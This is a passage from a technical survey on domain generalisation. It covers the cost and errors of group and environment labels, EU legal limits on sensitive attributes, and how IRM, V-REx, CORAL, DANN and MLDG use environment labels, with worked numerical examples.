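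Researchers often lose these labels when they prepare the data. The handwritten digits in NIST, the collection behind MNIST, came from different writers under different conditions. MNIST's creators shuffled the images so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes of writers. This makes test accuracy a good estimate of accuracy on more digits from the same mix, but Arjovsky and colleagues write that shuffling "discards what information is stable across writers". Researchers could undo the shuffling if each image kept its writer's number, but the standard MNIST files contain only images and digit labels, so researchers cannot use them to treat writers as environments.

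Images scraped from the web may never have had environment labels. *Domain Generalization Using a Mixture of Multiple Latent Domains* (2019) points out that such datasets mix several domains without any record of which image belongs to which. Deecke, Hospedales and Bilen (2020) note in *Latent Domain Learning with Dynamic Residual Adapters* that somebody would have to go through the images and mark the studio photographs, clipart and sketches. An environment label then costs as much as a group label. A crawler can store each image's web address for free, but the address may not identify the domain, because one site may host both photographs and drawings.

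### Labels that somebody has to add

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, call labelling attributes for every example "a costly human endeavour". They worked with four standard datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Attribute | Training examples | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background | 4,795 | 56 |
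| CelebA | Blond or not | Gender | 162,770 | 1,387 |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another | Negation word in the second sentence | 206,175 | 1,521 |
| CivilComments | Toxic online comment or not | Mention of an identity, such as "Muslim" | 269,038 | 12,731 |

Assuming an annotator needs five seconds per yes/no judgement, which is fairly fast, labelling one attribute in CelebA takes 226 hours. Asking about each of the eight identities in CivilComments separately takes 2,989 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work for one person. Having three people judge each example to catch mistakes triples both figures.

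Some attributes are much cheaper to label. For MultiNLI, a short script can search the second sentence for negation words. In Waterbirds, the background of every image was already known when the dataset was made. CelebA and CivilComments came with annotations from earlier projects. Researchers who test a new method on these four datasets therefore pay almost nothing for group labels, but a company using its own data would have to pay for them.

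Group labels also require knowing which attribute to label. A tumour classifier might fail because of the stain, the scanner or the patient's age. Labelling ten candidate attributes can cost up to ten times as much as labelling one, and may still miss the one that causes the failures. Environment labels don't require identifying that attribute.

Looking at a model's mistakes on held-out data is an easy first step. Suppose a hair-colour classifier is right for 95% of blond women and 60% of blond men. Men make up only 5.7% of the blond people in CelebA, but they would make up about a third of the blond people it misclassifies. Somebody who looks through a hundred of these mistakes would probably notice the pattern. This doesn't work as well for attributes that people cannot see, such as scanner settings.

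### How the number of groups grows

Every yes/no attribute doubles the number of groups. With $C$ classes and $k$ such attributes, the number is

$$|\mathcal{G}| = C \cdot 2^k$$

Two classes and ten binary attributes make 2,048 groups. Going from one attribute to ten multiplies the labelling work by at most ten but the number of groups by 512.

Spread evenly over 2,048 groups, the images in Waterbirds would come to about two per group. CelebA would have 79, which sounds workable, but real groups are never even. Take a dataset the size of CelebA with two equally common classes and ten independent attributes, each present in 10% of the images:

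| Attributes present | Number of groups | Expected images in each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 28,377 |
| 1 | 20 | 3,153 |
| 2 | 90 | 350 |
| 3 | 240 | 39 |
| 4 | 420 | 4 |
| 5 or more | 1,276 | less than 1 |

Worst-group accuracy is then meaningless. Nearly 200 of the groups with exactly five attributes would contain at least one image, and most of those only one. A model that is right 90% of the time in every group will almost certainly get at least one of those single images wrong, which makes its measured worst-group accuracy 0%.

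The usual solution is to consider fewer combinations. Taking the ten attributes one at a time gives 40 overlapping groups, the smallest of which would have about 8,100 images. But the model could then fail on some combination of attributes without anybody noticing.

### Coarse labels and wrong labels

CivilComments shows the same trade-off in a real dataset. Its annotations cover eight identities (male, female, LGBT, black, white, Christian, Muslim and other religion). Combining these with the two classes would give 512 groups. For training with group DRO, Idrissi and colleagues followed earlier work and merged the eight into one attribute recording whether a comment mentions any of them. This leaves four reasonably large groups, but the attribute no longer distinguishes comments about Christians from comments about Muslims.

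Merging identities into one group can hide a serious failure on one of them. The merged group of toxic comments that mention an identity has 17,784 members. Suppose 1,000 of them concern one particular identity, and a model recognises only 40% of those but 90% of the rest. Its accuracy on the merged group is 87%, so neither the training method nor the person checking the results is likely to detect the failure.

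A label can also be accurate but too narrow. The MultiNLI negation attribute covers only the words "no", "never", "nobody" and "nothing", so a sentence whose only negation is "not" is labelled as having no negation. Idrissi and colleagues kept this short list to compare their results with earlier ones.

Plain labelling errors do the most damage in rare groups. Let $\pi$ be the share of a class that has the rare attribute, and let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that an attribute label is wrong. Among the examples that carry the rare label, the share that does not belong there is

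$$\frac{(1-\pi)\,\varepsilon}{(1-\pi)\,\varepsilon + \pi\,(1-\varepsilon)}$$

In the Waterbirds training set, 56 of 1,113 waterbirds are on land, so $\pi$ is 5%. If 1% of the background labels are wrong, 16% of the images labelled as waterbirds on land are really on water. If 5% are wrong, the share rises to half. These mislabelled images are the easy cases that the group was supposed to exclude, so in a validation set with the same proportions they would make a model look better than it is. With an annotator who is 95% accurate, a model that gets 60% of waterbirds on land and 95% of waterbirds on water right would appear to score about 78% on the rare group.

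Environment labels can also be wrong, for instance when somebody merges the archives of several clinics and mixes up the codes. *Rethinking domain generalization in medical image segmentation* (2025) tested an extreme case by shuffling the labels that recorded which medical centre each training image came from, then training two methods that rely on them, DoFE and CDDSA. Both did worse on a new centre than when trained with the correct labels. Shuffling is much harsher than ordinary clerical error, so the experiment shows that these methods use the labels, but it gives little indication of how much a few percent of errors would matter.

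### When recorded domains miss the real variation

Correct labels can still divide the data in an unhelpful way. For example, labelling camera-trap photographs by camera groups day and night images together, though the difference between day and night may matter more than which camera took them.

Thopalli, Katoch and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Domain Discovery from Multiple Sources to Improve Zero-Shot Generalization*, tested whether other divisions work better. They modified group DRO to ignore the recorded domains. Every 300 training steps, their version sorts all the training images into four clusters according to the network's current features, and it treats the clusters as the groups. They compared it with ordinary group DRO and pooled training on four image collections, each time testing on a domain left out of training:

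| Test accuracy (%) | Pooled training | Group DRO, recorded domains | Group DRO, clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS (photos, art, cartoons, sketches) | 85.5 | 84.4 | 86.7 |
| VLCS (four photo datasets) | 77.5 | 76.7 | 79.8 |
| OfficeHome (art, clipart, product images, photos) | 66.5 | 66.0 | 67.1 |
| TerraIncognita (four camera-trap locations) | 46.1 | 43.2 | 47.5 |

Group DRO with the recorded domains did slightly worse than pooled training everywhere, so the labels don't seem to have helped it. Group DRO with clusters did better than both. The largest gain was at one camera location in TerraIncognita, where accuracy rose from 41.2% to 50.7%. However, the version with clusters also had an extra term in its loss and used four groups instead of three recorded training domains, so the clusters may not account for all of the improvement. Its lead over pooled training on TerraIncognita is also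 within the noise.

Deecke and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for test images from the same domains as the training images. On PACS, four networks, each trained on one recorded domain, averaged 94.4%, while a single network trained on all the data reached 92.9%. A network trained without domain labels, which learned small corrections and applied them based on each image's appearance, reached 95.4%. The comparison puts the recorded labels at somewhat of a disadvantage, because each of the four networks was trained on only part of the data.

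Using the recorded labels gave the best results on a combination of nine quite different datasets, ranging from aircraft to handwritten characters. Separate networks, which relied on those labels, averaged 87.0%, compared with 86.5% for the label-free network and 84.7% for the single ordinary network. The gaps were much wider on a dataset of human actions that made up 1.6% of the data, where the scores were 73.0%, 63.9% and 58.3% respectively. Recorded labels seem to be most useful when they mark large differences that a network would otherwise neglect because one group has little data.

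Whether domain labels help also depends on how a method uses them, so one method's failure doesn't show that a dataset's labels are useless. On OfficeHome, group DRO had gained nothing from the recorded domains. *What's in a Latent?* (2025) used an image-generating diffusion model to compute features, averaged them within each domain, and gave the averages to the classifier as additional inputs. This beat the strongest competing method by 3%.

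### Legal limits in the EU

The law protects many of the attributes that people worry about most. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. These categories include ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, health and sexual orientation. Gender and age are not among them, but they are still personal data when they concern an identifiable person.

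The EU's AI Act provides a legal basis for using such data to find and correct bias. It originally covered only providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning the companies that develop them or put them on the market. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that provision with a new Article 4a, which also covers providers of other AI systems and organisations that merely use AI systems. The change entered into force on 27 July 2026, as Fazlioglu, in *Rewriting the rules of AI*, reports. While it was still a proposal, the EU's data protection authorities had asked that such processing remain strictly necessary, according to the National Law Review, and the final text has that requirement. It also sets six conditions:

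1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
2. Technical measures limit re-use of the data and protect it, for instance through pseudonymisation.
3. Only authorised people have access, under confidentiality obligations, and the organisation documents that access.
4. No other party receives the data or gets access to it.
5. The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
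6. Its records explain why it needed the sensitive data.

The fourth condition seems to rule out sending images of faces to an outside annotation firm to label ethnic origin, though lawyers may disagree about whether a contractor counts as another party. The fifth makes it hard to keep a labelled validation set for the next version of the model. The strict necessity requirement probably favours labelling a small sample over labelling everything.

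The exception is also limited to biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. A company could plausibly rely on it to check whether its risk-scoring tool works equally well for every ethnic group, but probably not to use ethnicity labels only in the hope of improving average accuracy in a new country.

A separate reform of the GDPR is under negotiation. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position on 21 October. According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, it would allow the use of sensitive data to train AI models, subject to new safeguards. The European Parliament had not settled its own position at that point.

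### Labelling with a model

A vision-language model, which takes an image and a question about it, can label every photograph in a dataset by answering "Is the background land or water?" A language model can label comments in the same way. This is far cheaper than paying people, but it only works for attributes recognisable from the example alone, so a model cannot reliably identify which of two hospitals with identical equipment produced a slide.

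The formula for labelling errors also applies to models, so a model with a low overall error rate can still label a small group badly. Suppose a model labels gender in CelebA with a 5% error rate. It would put 2,462 images in the group of blond men, and 1,144 of them would be women. This is easy to repair, because people can check those 2,462 images by hand and skip the other 160,000. The check removes the women from the group, but it does not recover the roughly 69 blond men whom the model labelled as women.

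The calculation assumes that errors are equally likely for every image, which may be too optimistic. A model that has learned to associate ducks with water may label the background as water when a duck is standing on grass. Its errors would then be concentrated in the group that the project is trying to find. If it made this mistake for 40% of the waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds training set, 22 of the 56 would be mixed in with more than a thousand waterbirds on water. Checking only the images with the rare label would miss all 22, so a project should also check a random sample of the images that the model assigned to the common group.

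The legal limits also apply when a model assigns the labels. A model's prediction of an identifiable person's ethnic origin probably counts as sensitive data too, and sending the photograph to another company's model is subject to the fourth condition.

### A worked budget

A team can label its whole training set, or only a validation set used to choose between models. Idrissi and colleagues needed attribute labels in the validation set for every method they compared, so labelling the training set adds to the expense of labelling the validation set.

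Suppose a dataset has the size and proportions of the CelebA training set, its class labels already exist, and one attribute needs labelling. At assumed prices, labelling each image costs $0.15 with three ordinary annotators at $0.05 each, or $5 with one expert.

The required size of the validation set depends on the smallest group. With 100 examples in a group and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 100}$, or 4 percentage points, so the measured accuracy will usually be within 8 points of the true value. That is coarse, but enough to detect a large failure. Blond men make up 0.85% of the images, so finding 100 of them in a random sample takes about 11,740 images.

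Drawing images by class means far fewer need group labels. About 1,750 images of blond people contain 100 men, and about 210 images of people who are not blond contain 100 of each gender. Sampling this way does not distort worst-group accuracy, because accuracy is measured separately for each group.

| What people label | Images | At $0.15 | At $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole training set | 162,770 | $24,416 | $813,850 |
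| Random validation set | 11,740 | $1,761 | $58,700 |
| Validation set drawn by class | 1,960 | $294 | $9,800 |
| Training images that a model labelled as blond men | 2,462 | $369 | $12,310 |

Labelling the whole training set by hand costs 83 times as much as labelling a validation set drawn by class, whatever the price per image. Fixed costs reduce this ratio. If writing instructions, running a pilot and getting legal advice cost $5,000 either way (again an assumption), the totals at the lower price per image are $29,416 for the training set and $5,294 for the validation set.

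The last row assumes the 5% error rate from above and excludes the cost of running the model, about $163 at an assumed $0.001 per image. If such a model is available, training labels are no longer much more expensive than validation labels. But a 5% error rate is optimistic for an attribute that takes an expert to recognise.

For a small dataset, labelling the whole training set can cost less than labelling a validation set. Labelling all 4,795 training images in Waterbirds would cost $719 at the lower price. A random validation set with 100 waterbirds on land would need about 8,560 images and cost $1,284 to label, while one drawn by class would need about 4,000 images and cost $600. The project would also have to collect the images for either validation set.

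## Training on labelled environments

Most methods that use environment labels keep the objective of pooled training and add a penalty to it:

$$\min_f \; \sum_{e} R^e(f) + \lambda \cdot \text{penalty}(f)$$

The penalty weight $\lambda$ sets how much extra training error the user accepts for a smaller penalty. When $\lambda = 0$, the method is pooled training with equally weighted environments. The penalty uses the environment labels to compare some quantity between environments. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) compares the best classifiers, V-REx compares the average errors, and CORAL and DANN compare the distributions of features. MLDG has no such penalty and uses the labels to hold out part of the training data at each step. All five methods date from 2015 to 2020.

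### From IRM to IRMv1

Arjovsky and colleagues write IRM as a two-level problem, with the definition of an invariant predictor as its constraint:

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \; \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \;\text{ for every training environment } e$$

The outer level chooses features $\Phi$ and a classifier $w$ with low total error. The inner level requires that, in each environment, no other classifier on the same features would do better. Solving this directly takes a lot of computation, because every change to the features means solving the inner problem again for every environment.

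The practical version, IRMv1, turns the conditions into a penalty. The squared distance between $w$ and the best classifier in each environment would be a poor choice of penalty. If the features include a spurious variable multiplied by a small number $c$, the best classifier multiplies it by something proportional to $1/c$ to compensate. The distance therefore grows without limit as $c$ approaches zero and drops to zero only when $c$ is exactly zero, so gradient descent would move away from the right answer.

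Arjovsky and colleagues instead measure how far $w$ is from satisfying the optimality condition, using the gradient of the error. They also fix $w$ at the number 1, so that $\Phi$ outputs the prediction itself. Otherwise the optimiser could shrink the features and enlarge the classifier to match, which reduces the penalty without changing a single prediction. The result is

$$\min_{\Phi} \; \sum_{e} R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left( \frac{\partial}{\partial w} R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \Big|_{w=1} \right)^2$$

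The derivative is the rate at which the error in environment $e$ changes when all predictions are scaled up slightly. For the usual convex losses, if the derivative is zero, no rescaling would reduce the error in that environment.

The environment label determines which examples go into each derivative before it is squared. The program estimates the square by multiplying derivatives from two separate random batches from the same environment. Squaring the derivative from one batch would overstate the penalty, since random noise also has a positive square.

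### IRMv1 on the two-variable example

In Arjovsky and colleagues' small regression example, $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$. The noise variance $\sigma^2$ is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. A linear rule $\hat Y = aX_1 + bX_2$ has the expected squared error

$$R^e = \sigma^2(1-a-b)^2 + \sigma^2(1-b)^2 + b^2$$

and the derivative in the penalty is

$$g^e = 2b^2 - 2\sigma^2\big[(a+b)(1-a-b) + b(1-b)\big]$$

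With equal amounts of data from both environments, pooled least squares gives the same rule as a single environment with variance 15, which is $a = 1/16$ and $b = 15/16$. It compares with three other rules as follows:

| Rule | $(a, b)$ | Error at 10 | Error at 20 | Derivative at 10 | Derivative at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | (1/16, 15/16) | 0.918 | 0.957 | +0.586 | −0.586 |
| Invariant | (1, 0) | 10 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
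| Always predict zero | (0, 0) | 20 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy $X_2$ | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | +2 | +2 |

The pooled rule's two derivatives must sum to zero, because pooled training has already minimised the total error and rescaling cannot reduce it further. Without labels, one could compute only this sum, so the penalty would be zero. Labels make it possible to square each derivative before adding, which gives a penalty of $0.586^2 + 0.586^2 \approx 0.687$.

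This is a small penalty for a rule that relies almost entirely on the spurious variable. The best rescaling would multiply its predictions by 0.985 in the first environment and 1.008 in the second, so it is nearly optimal in both. The invariant rule, meanwhile, has a total error of 30 instead of 1.875. It therefore has the lower objective only if

$$\lambda > \frac{30 - 1.875}{0.687} \approx 41$$

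At $\lambda = 41$, however, the objective's minimum is at about (0.61, 0.58) rather than at either of these rules, and it still gives $X_2$ a large weight. At $\lambda = 10{,}000$ the minimum is at about (0.98, 0.12). If a new environment fixed $X_2$ at a million, even that rule would be off by more than 100,000. For large $\lambda$, the weight on $X_2$ is inversely proportional to the cube root of $\lambda$, so halving the weight requires making $\lambda$ about eight times as large. Arjovsky and colleagues' sample code for a similar problem weights the penalty 100,000 times as heavily as the error.

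The example also shows why IRM needs more than one environment. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$(a+b)(1-a-b) + b(1-b) = \frac{b^2}{\sigma^2}$$

For one value of $\sigma^2$, this is one equation in two unknowns, and its solutions form an ellipse. The ellipse passes through that environment's own least-squares rule, which has the lowest error of any rule there, so IRM with one environment is ordinary regression. With a second environment, the left side must equal both $b^2/10$ and $b^2/20$, which is possible only if $b = 0$. The equation then reduces to $a(1-a) = 0$, so the only solutions are (1, 0) and (0, 0). IRM returns (1, 0), the invariant rule, because it has the lower error.

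Arjovsky and colleagues also tested larger versions of the problem, with ten causes, ten effects and three training environments. In most of them, IRMv1 estimated the weights orders of magnitude more accurately than pooled training did. On Colored MNIST, IRMv1 reached 66.9% accuracy in the test environment and pooled training reached 17.1%, though the researchers chose IRMv1's settings using test results.

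### Where IRMv1 departs from IRM

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, showed that IRMv1 can accept predictors that the two-level objective rules out. They reduced Colored MNIST to a label $Y$ and two features, $X_1$ for the digit's shape and $X_2$ for its colour, each equal to $+1$ or $-1$. In their failing case, shape disagrees with the label 10% of the time everywhere. Colour disagrees 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other, and 90% in the test environment. With half the squared error as the loss, the predictors are:

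| Predictor | Output if shape and colour are both $+1$ | Output if shape is $+1$, colour $-1$ | Training losses | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15, 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Invariant | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18, 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, $\lambda \to \infty$ | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15, 0.17 | 0.38 |

So IRMv1 relies on colour more than pooled training does, and has a higher test loss. This happens because its penalty checks only whether rescaling all the outputs together would reduce each environment's loss. When shape and colour are both $+1$, the true average of $Y$ is 0.95 in one environment and 0.93 in the other, so an output of 0.96 is too high. When they disagree, the averages are 0.38 and 0.50, so an output of 0.29 is too low. These two errors cancel in the derivative of the loss with respect to the scale. The full IRM constraint would rule them out if it allowed any function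 as the classifier, since it would then compare the average of $Y$ separately for each value of the features.

Adding environments does not help if colour disagrees with the label less than 28% of the time in all of them. In this example, the false solution satisfies the IRMv1 condition at every rate of disagreement. This problem is different from having too few environments for the number of spurious dimensions.

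It is less clear how much this matters in practice. All three predictors in the table follow shape when it conflicts with colour, so they make the same yes/no decisions and differ only in confidence. When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on images with these probabilities, IRMv1 had about the same test loss as pooled training. IRMv1's failure was clearer with a network that processed shape and colour separately. On the original Colored MNIST, where colour is the stronger feature, IRMv1 still did much better than pooled training. Arjovsky and colleagues had asked whether non-invariant predictors could pass the linear check, but left the question open.

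One way to close the gap is to allow more flexible classifiers. In *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020) give each environment its own classifier and predict with the average of them all. Training changes one environment's classifier at a time to reduce the error in that environment, and can stop only when no such change helps. Since changing one classifier can turn the average into any other classifier, the average must then be optimal in every environment. They prove that the stopping points are exactly the invariant predictors, for both linear and non-linear classifiers.

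This does not remove the need to find suitable features. If the classifiers in the regression example are linear and use both $X_1$ and $X_2$, the best weights are (1/11, 10/11) in one environment and (1/21, 20/21) in the other. No average of the classifiers can equal both, so training has no stopping point until the representation drops $X_2$.

The hard version of the IRMv1 constraint can also fail on finite data. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which it finds the invariant predictor, then changed the probabilities by at most half a percentage point to imitate sampling error. The only predictor that still satisfied the constraint exactly was one that always outputs zero. A moderate $\lambda$ avoids this because it allows small violations. But removing most of the spurious weight in the regression example required a very large $\lambda$, so the user needs enough data for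 a large penalty to be safe.

Even the full IRM objective can lead to the worse of two invariant predictors. Kamath and colleagues constructed a case where one predictor has a loss of 0.47 in every environment, and IRM instead selects another with a slightly lower loss in the training environments but a loss of up to 0.50 elsewhere. The harm is small, but the example shows that an invariant relation between features and label does not guarantee an invariant error.

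### V-REx and equal errors

V-REx requires the errors themselves to be equal. Krueger and colleagues proposed it in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020), with the variance of the training errors as the penalty:

$$\min_f \; \sum_{e} R^e(f) + \beta \, \mathrm{Var}\big(R^1(f), \dots, R^m(f)\big)$$

The environment label determines which average each example's loss belongs to. This is simpler than IRMv1, which needs a derivative for each environment.

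Colored MNIST is a good case for V-REx, which adds $\beta$ times the variance of the losses across environments to their total. A classifier that predicts from colour is wrong 20% of the time in one training environment and 10% in the other, while one that predicts from shape is wrong 25% of the time in both. With these error rates as the losses, colour has a total of 0.30 and a variance of 0.0025, and shape has a total of 0.50 and no variance. The V-REx objective is therefore lower for shape once $\beta$ exceeds 0.20/0.0025, or 80.

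The name (short for variance risk extrapolation) comes from a related argument about what happens if the difference between environments continues in the same direction. Colour's error rises from 10% to 20% between the two environments, so another step of the same size would bring it to 30%, above shape's 25%. A method that considered only the worse of the two training environments would still favour colour, because colour's error there is 20% and shape's is 25%.

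Krueger and colleagues prove that equal errors identify the causes of $Y$ in a linear model if each input variable is fixed at three different values in separate environments. They assume that all the causes are among the inputs and that the label is equally noisy in every environment. The second assumption matters more in practice, since an environment can have a higher error simply because its labels are harder to predict.

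The regression example violates it. The errors at the two noise levels differ by

$$R^{20} - R^{10} = 10\big[(1-a-b)^2 + (1-b)^2\big]$$

which is zero only for $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. V-REx with a very large $\beta$ therefore copies $X_2$, the spurious variable. The invariant rule has errors of 10 and 20, so V-REx penalises it heavily for a difference that no predictor based on $X_1$ could remove. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge the weakness, and report that V-REx did poorly on the larger versions of this problem when the label noise varied.

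If one hospital's slides are blurrier than the others', the best invariant classifier will make more mistakes there. V-REx can then reduce its penalty by making the classifier worse at the other hospitals.

V-REx can handle some shifts that IRM does not address. Krueger and colleagues made versions of Colored MNIST in which the mix of classes, digits or shades also differed between environments. They tried 340 random settings for each method at each level of imbalance. At some of the most severe levels, IRM never did better than guessing, while V-REx did so in 2% to 24% of trials. Even with V-REx, a user would have had to find one of the few settings that worked.

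### Matching feature distributions

CORAL and DANN aim to learn features whose distribution is the same in every environment. Both come from domain adaptation, where they compare the training data with the target data. In domain generalisation, they compare the training environments with each other, either in pairs or all at once.

CORAL, short for correlation alignment, compares covariance matrices, which record how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, define the loss for two environments with $d$ features as

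$$\ell_{\text{CORAL}} = \frac{1}{4d^2} \lVert C_1 - C_2 \rVert_F^2$$

where the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The environment label determines which covariance matrix each example contributes to. A network could make this loss zero by giving every input the same features, so Sun and Saenko train it together with the ordinary classification loss.

Two distributions can have the same covariance but different shapes. For example, a feature that is $-1$ or $+1$ with equal probability has the same mean and variance as a standard normal feature. CORAL cannot distinguish the two, as *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) acknowledges.

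DANN can detect such differences because it learns its own comparison. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues described it in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015). It works as follows:

1. A feature extractor turns each input into features.
2. A label predictor learns to predict the class from those features.
3. A domain classifier learns to predict the environment from the same features.
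4. During training, a gradient reversal layer flips the sign of the domain classifier's gradient before it reaches the feature extractor. The extractor therefore changes in the direction that makes the environments harder to tell apart.

In DANN the environment label is the target that the domain classifier learns to predict.

Matching fails on the regression example because the useful feature, $X_1$, has a different distribution in each environment. Its variance is 10 in one and 20 in the other. A feature $aX_1 + bX_2$ has variance $\sigma^2[(a+b)^2 + b^2] + b^2$, which is the same in both environments only if $a$ and $b$ are zero, so strict matching would discard both variables.

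In Colored MNIST, about half the images are red and half green in every environment, so colour has the same distribution everywhere. The environments differ only in how colour relates to the label, and neither CORAL nor DANN uses the label when comparing features. A network that classifies by colour can therefore incur almost no penalty from either method, and it has a lower training error than one that classifies by shape.

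Matching also causes errors when class proportions differ between environments. If 50% of the slides at one hospital contain tumours and 90% at another do, a classifier on perfectly matched features has to flag the same share of slides at both, so its error rates at the two hospitals add up to at least 40 percentage points. Arjovsky and colleagues use the same proportions for a labelled source and an unlabelled target, and write that accuracy on the target would be at most 20%. The correct limit seems to be 60%, since a classifier that flags half the target's slides can be right about those and about the 10% without tumours. Ordinary training on the source alone would not impose this limit.

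The class-conditional form of DANN addresses this by comparing features separately within each class, so different class proportions no longer matter. It can also handle Colored MNIST, because among images with the same label, the share of each colour differs between environments while the mix of shapes stays the same. Matching therefore removes colour and keeps shape. Arjovsky and colleagues accept that it could do as well as IRM there.

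Its assumption is that the useful features have the same distribution within each class, which is false if the inputs themselves change. Take Colored MNIST without colour, and let the digits 0 to 4 make up 50% of images in one environment and 90% in another. Shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in both, so a classifier based on shape is invariant. But among images labelled 0, the share that really show a low digit is 75% in the first environment and

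$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.75}{0.9 \times 0.75 + 0.1 \times 0.25} \approx 96\%$$

in the second. Class-conditional matching would treat shape as unstable and remove it. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that for a noisy label, almost any change in the input distribution has this effect.

### MLDG and held-out environments

Meta-learning for domain generalisation (MLDG), introduced in *Learning to Generalize* (2017), imitates the move to a new environment during training. At each step it uses the environment labels to divide the training environments into a virtual training set and a virtual test set. The version described in *Sequential Learning for Domain Generalization* (2020) holds out one environment at random each time. With $F$ for the loss on the virtual training set and $G$ for the loss on the virtual test set, a step consists of the following:

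1. Compute the gradient of $F$ and take a trial step to $\theta' = \theta - \alpha \nabla F(\theta)$.
2. Measure $G$ at the trial parameters $\theta'$.
3. Update the original parameters $\theta$ to reduce $F(\theta) + \beta\, G(\theta')$.

For a small trial step,

$$G(\theta') \approx G(\theta) - \alpha \, \nabla F(\theta) \cdot \nabla G(\theta)$$

The last term is largest when the two gradients point in the same direction. MLDG therefore favours parameters at which improving performance in one environment also improves it in the others. It doesn't require a particular network design, but differentiating through the trial step adds computation to each update.

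The method relies on the training environments differing from each other in much the same way as they differ from the test environment. In the regression example, they do not. The best rule at variance 10, (1/11, 10/11), has an error of only 0.99 at variance 20, where the invariant rule has an error of 20. Holding out either environment therefore favours rules that rely on $X_2$. The held-out test would reveal the problem only if the relation between $X_2$ and $Y$ broke in one of the training environments.

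IRM finds the invariant rule from the same two environments and MLDG does not, even though MLDG's rotating held-out environment seems to test generalisation more directly than IRM's penalty. This is because IRM is sensitive to a small change in the best weights, whereas MLDG is sensitive to the resulting change in error, which is tiny.

### When IRM has an advantage over pooled training

Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) argue in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* that whether IRM improves on pooled training depends on how the data arise. Under covariate shift, where only the distribution of the inputs changes, a predictor that uses all the features is already invariant, so IRM has no features to remove. They prove that IRM and pooled training reach the same solution in this case and need similar amounts of data.

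The result requires that every possible input occur in every environment and that the correct rule be among the models considered. A hospital with a new type of scanner would violate the first condition. Pooled training could then do badly, but IRM's theory would offer no particular remedy.

Pooled training keeps using spurious features, even with unlimited data, when some of the inputs are effects of the label, like $X_2$ in the regression example. The same happens when a hidden factor influences both an input and the label. For example, a clinic may use its portable scanner mainly for very ill patients, so the type of scanner is correlated with the diagnosis. Ahuja and colleagues show that in these cases IRM's solution comes within about $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of the invariant one, where $\epsilon$ is the allowed violation of IRM's constraint. The number of examples needed grows as $1/\epsilon^2$.

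This guarantee covers linear and polynomial models. For a polynomial of degree $p$ with $n$ inputs, the number of environments needed grows roughly as $n^p$, so ten inputs and degree three suggest on the order of a thousand environments.

Ahuja and colleagues tested their account on versions of Colored MNIST, using between 1,000 and 60,000 training images. Under covariate shift, neither IRM nor pooled training was clearly better. When colour was an effect of the label, IRM had a much lower error in the test environment than pooled training. When a hidden factor linked colour and label, IRM's error was 45%, only slightly better than guessing, while pooled training's was 70%.

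It is probably worth checking how a dataset was labelled before trying IRM. If annotators labelled photographs by looking at them, the label is a function of the image and should depend on it in much the same way in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues make this point, and think it helps explain why pooled training works so well on such datasets. They contrast this with predicting the result of a tumour biopsy from an X-ray, where the disease causes both the image and the result. In principle, IRM has more to offer in that case.

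### Overfitting in large networks

The penalties of IRMv1 and V-REx stop working when a large network fits every training example. If the training error is close to zero in every environment, its variance across environments is too, whatever features the network uses.

The IRMv1 penalty disappears for a similar reason. With the logistic loss and a score of $m$ in favour of the correct class, the derivative for one example has size $m/(1+e^m)$. This is 0.27 at a score of 1 and 0.00045 at a score of 10, where its square is about 0.0000002. With a penalty weight of 10,000, the penalty adds 0.002 per environment if every example has a score of 10, compared with more than 700 if every score is 1. A network can therefore reduce the penalty to almost nothing by memorising the examples it cannot classify from the background or colour.

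MLDG has the same weakness, because the network also trains on the examples in its virtual test set at other steps. CORAL and DANN are less affected, since the features can still differ between environments after the training errors have disappeared. But their penalties do not measure whether a feature's relation to the label is stable across environments.

Arjovsky and colleagues are more optimistic about large networks. They point out that when many solutions fit the training data, training tends to find a simple one, and spurious features are often simpler than the real ones. In their example, predicting from the cause takes enormous weights and predicting from the effect takes tiny ones, but the relation between effect and label changes tenfold between environments. They argue that a method based on invariance should detect that change and favour predicting from the cause. This seems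 right as long as the penalty can still register the change, which requires training errors above zero. Smaller networks, stronger regularisation and early stopping help prevent the errors from reaching zero, but they worsen the fit.

They also note that if some predictor has zero error in every possible environment, fitting the training data perfectly is a sensible way to look for it. Ruling out the other predictors that fit equally well would require data from a great many environments.

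### Variants from 2025 and 2026

These penalties share weaknesses that are hard to fix by changing the formula. Rosenfeld and colleagues extended their negative results on IRM, including the threshold on the number of environments, to V-REx and several similar methods. Two methods from 2025 change the approach more substantially.

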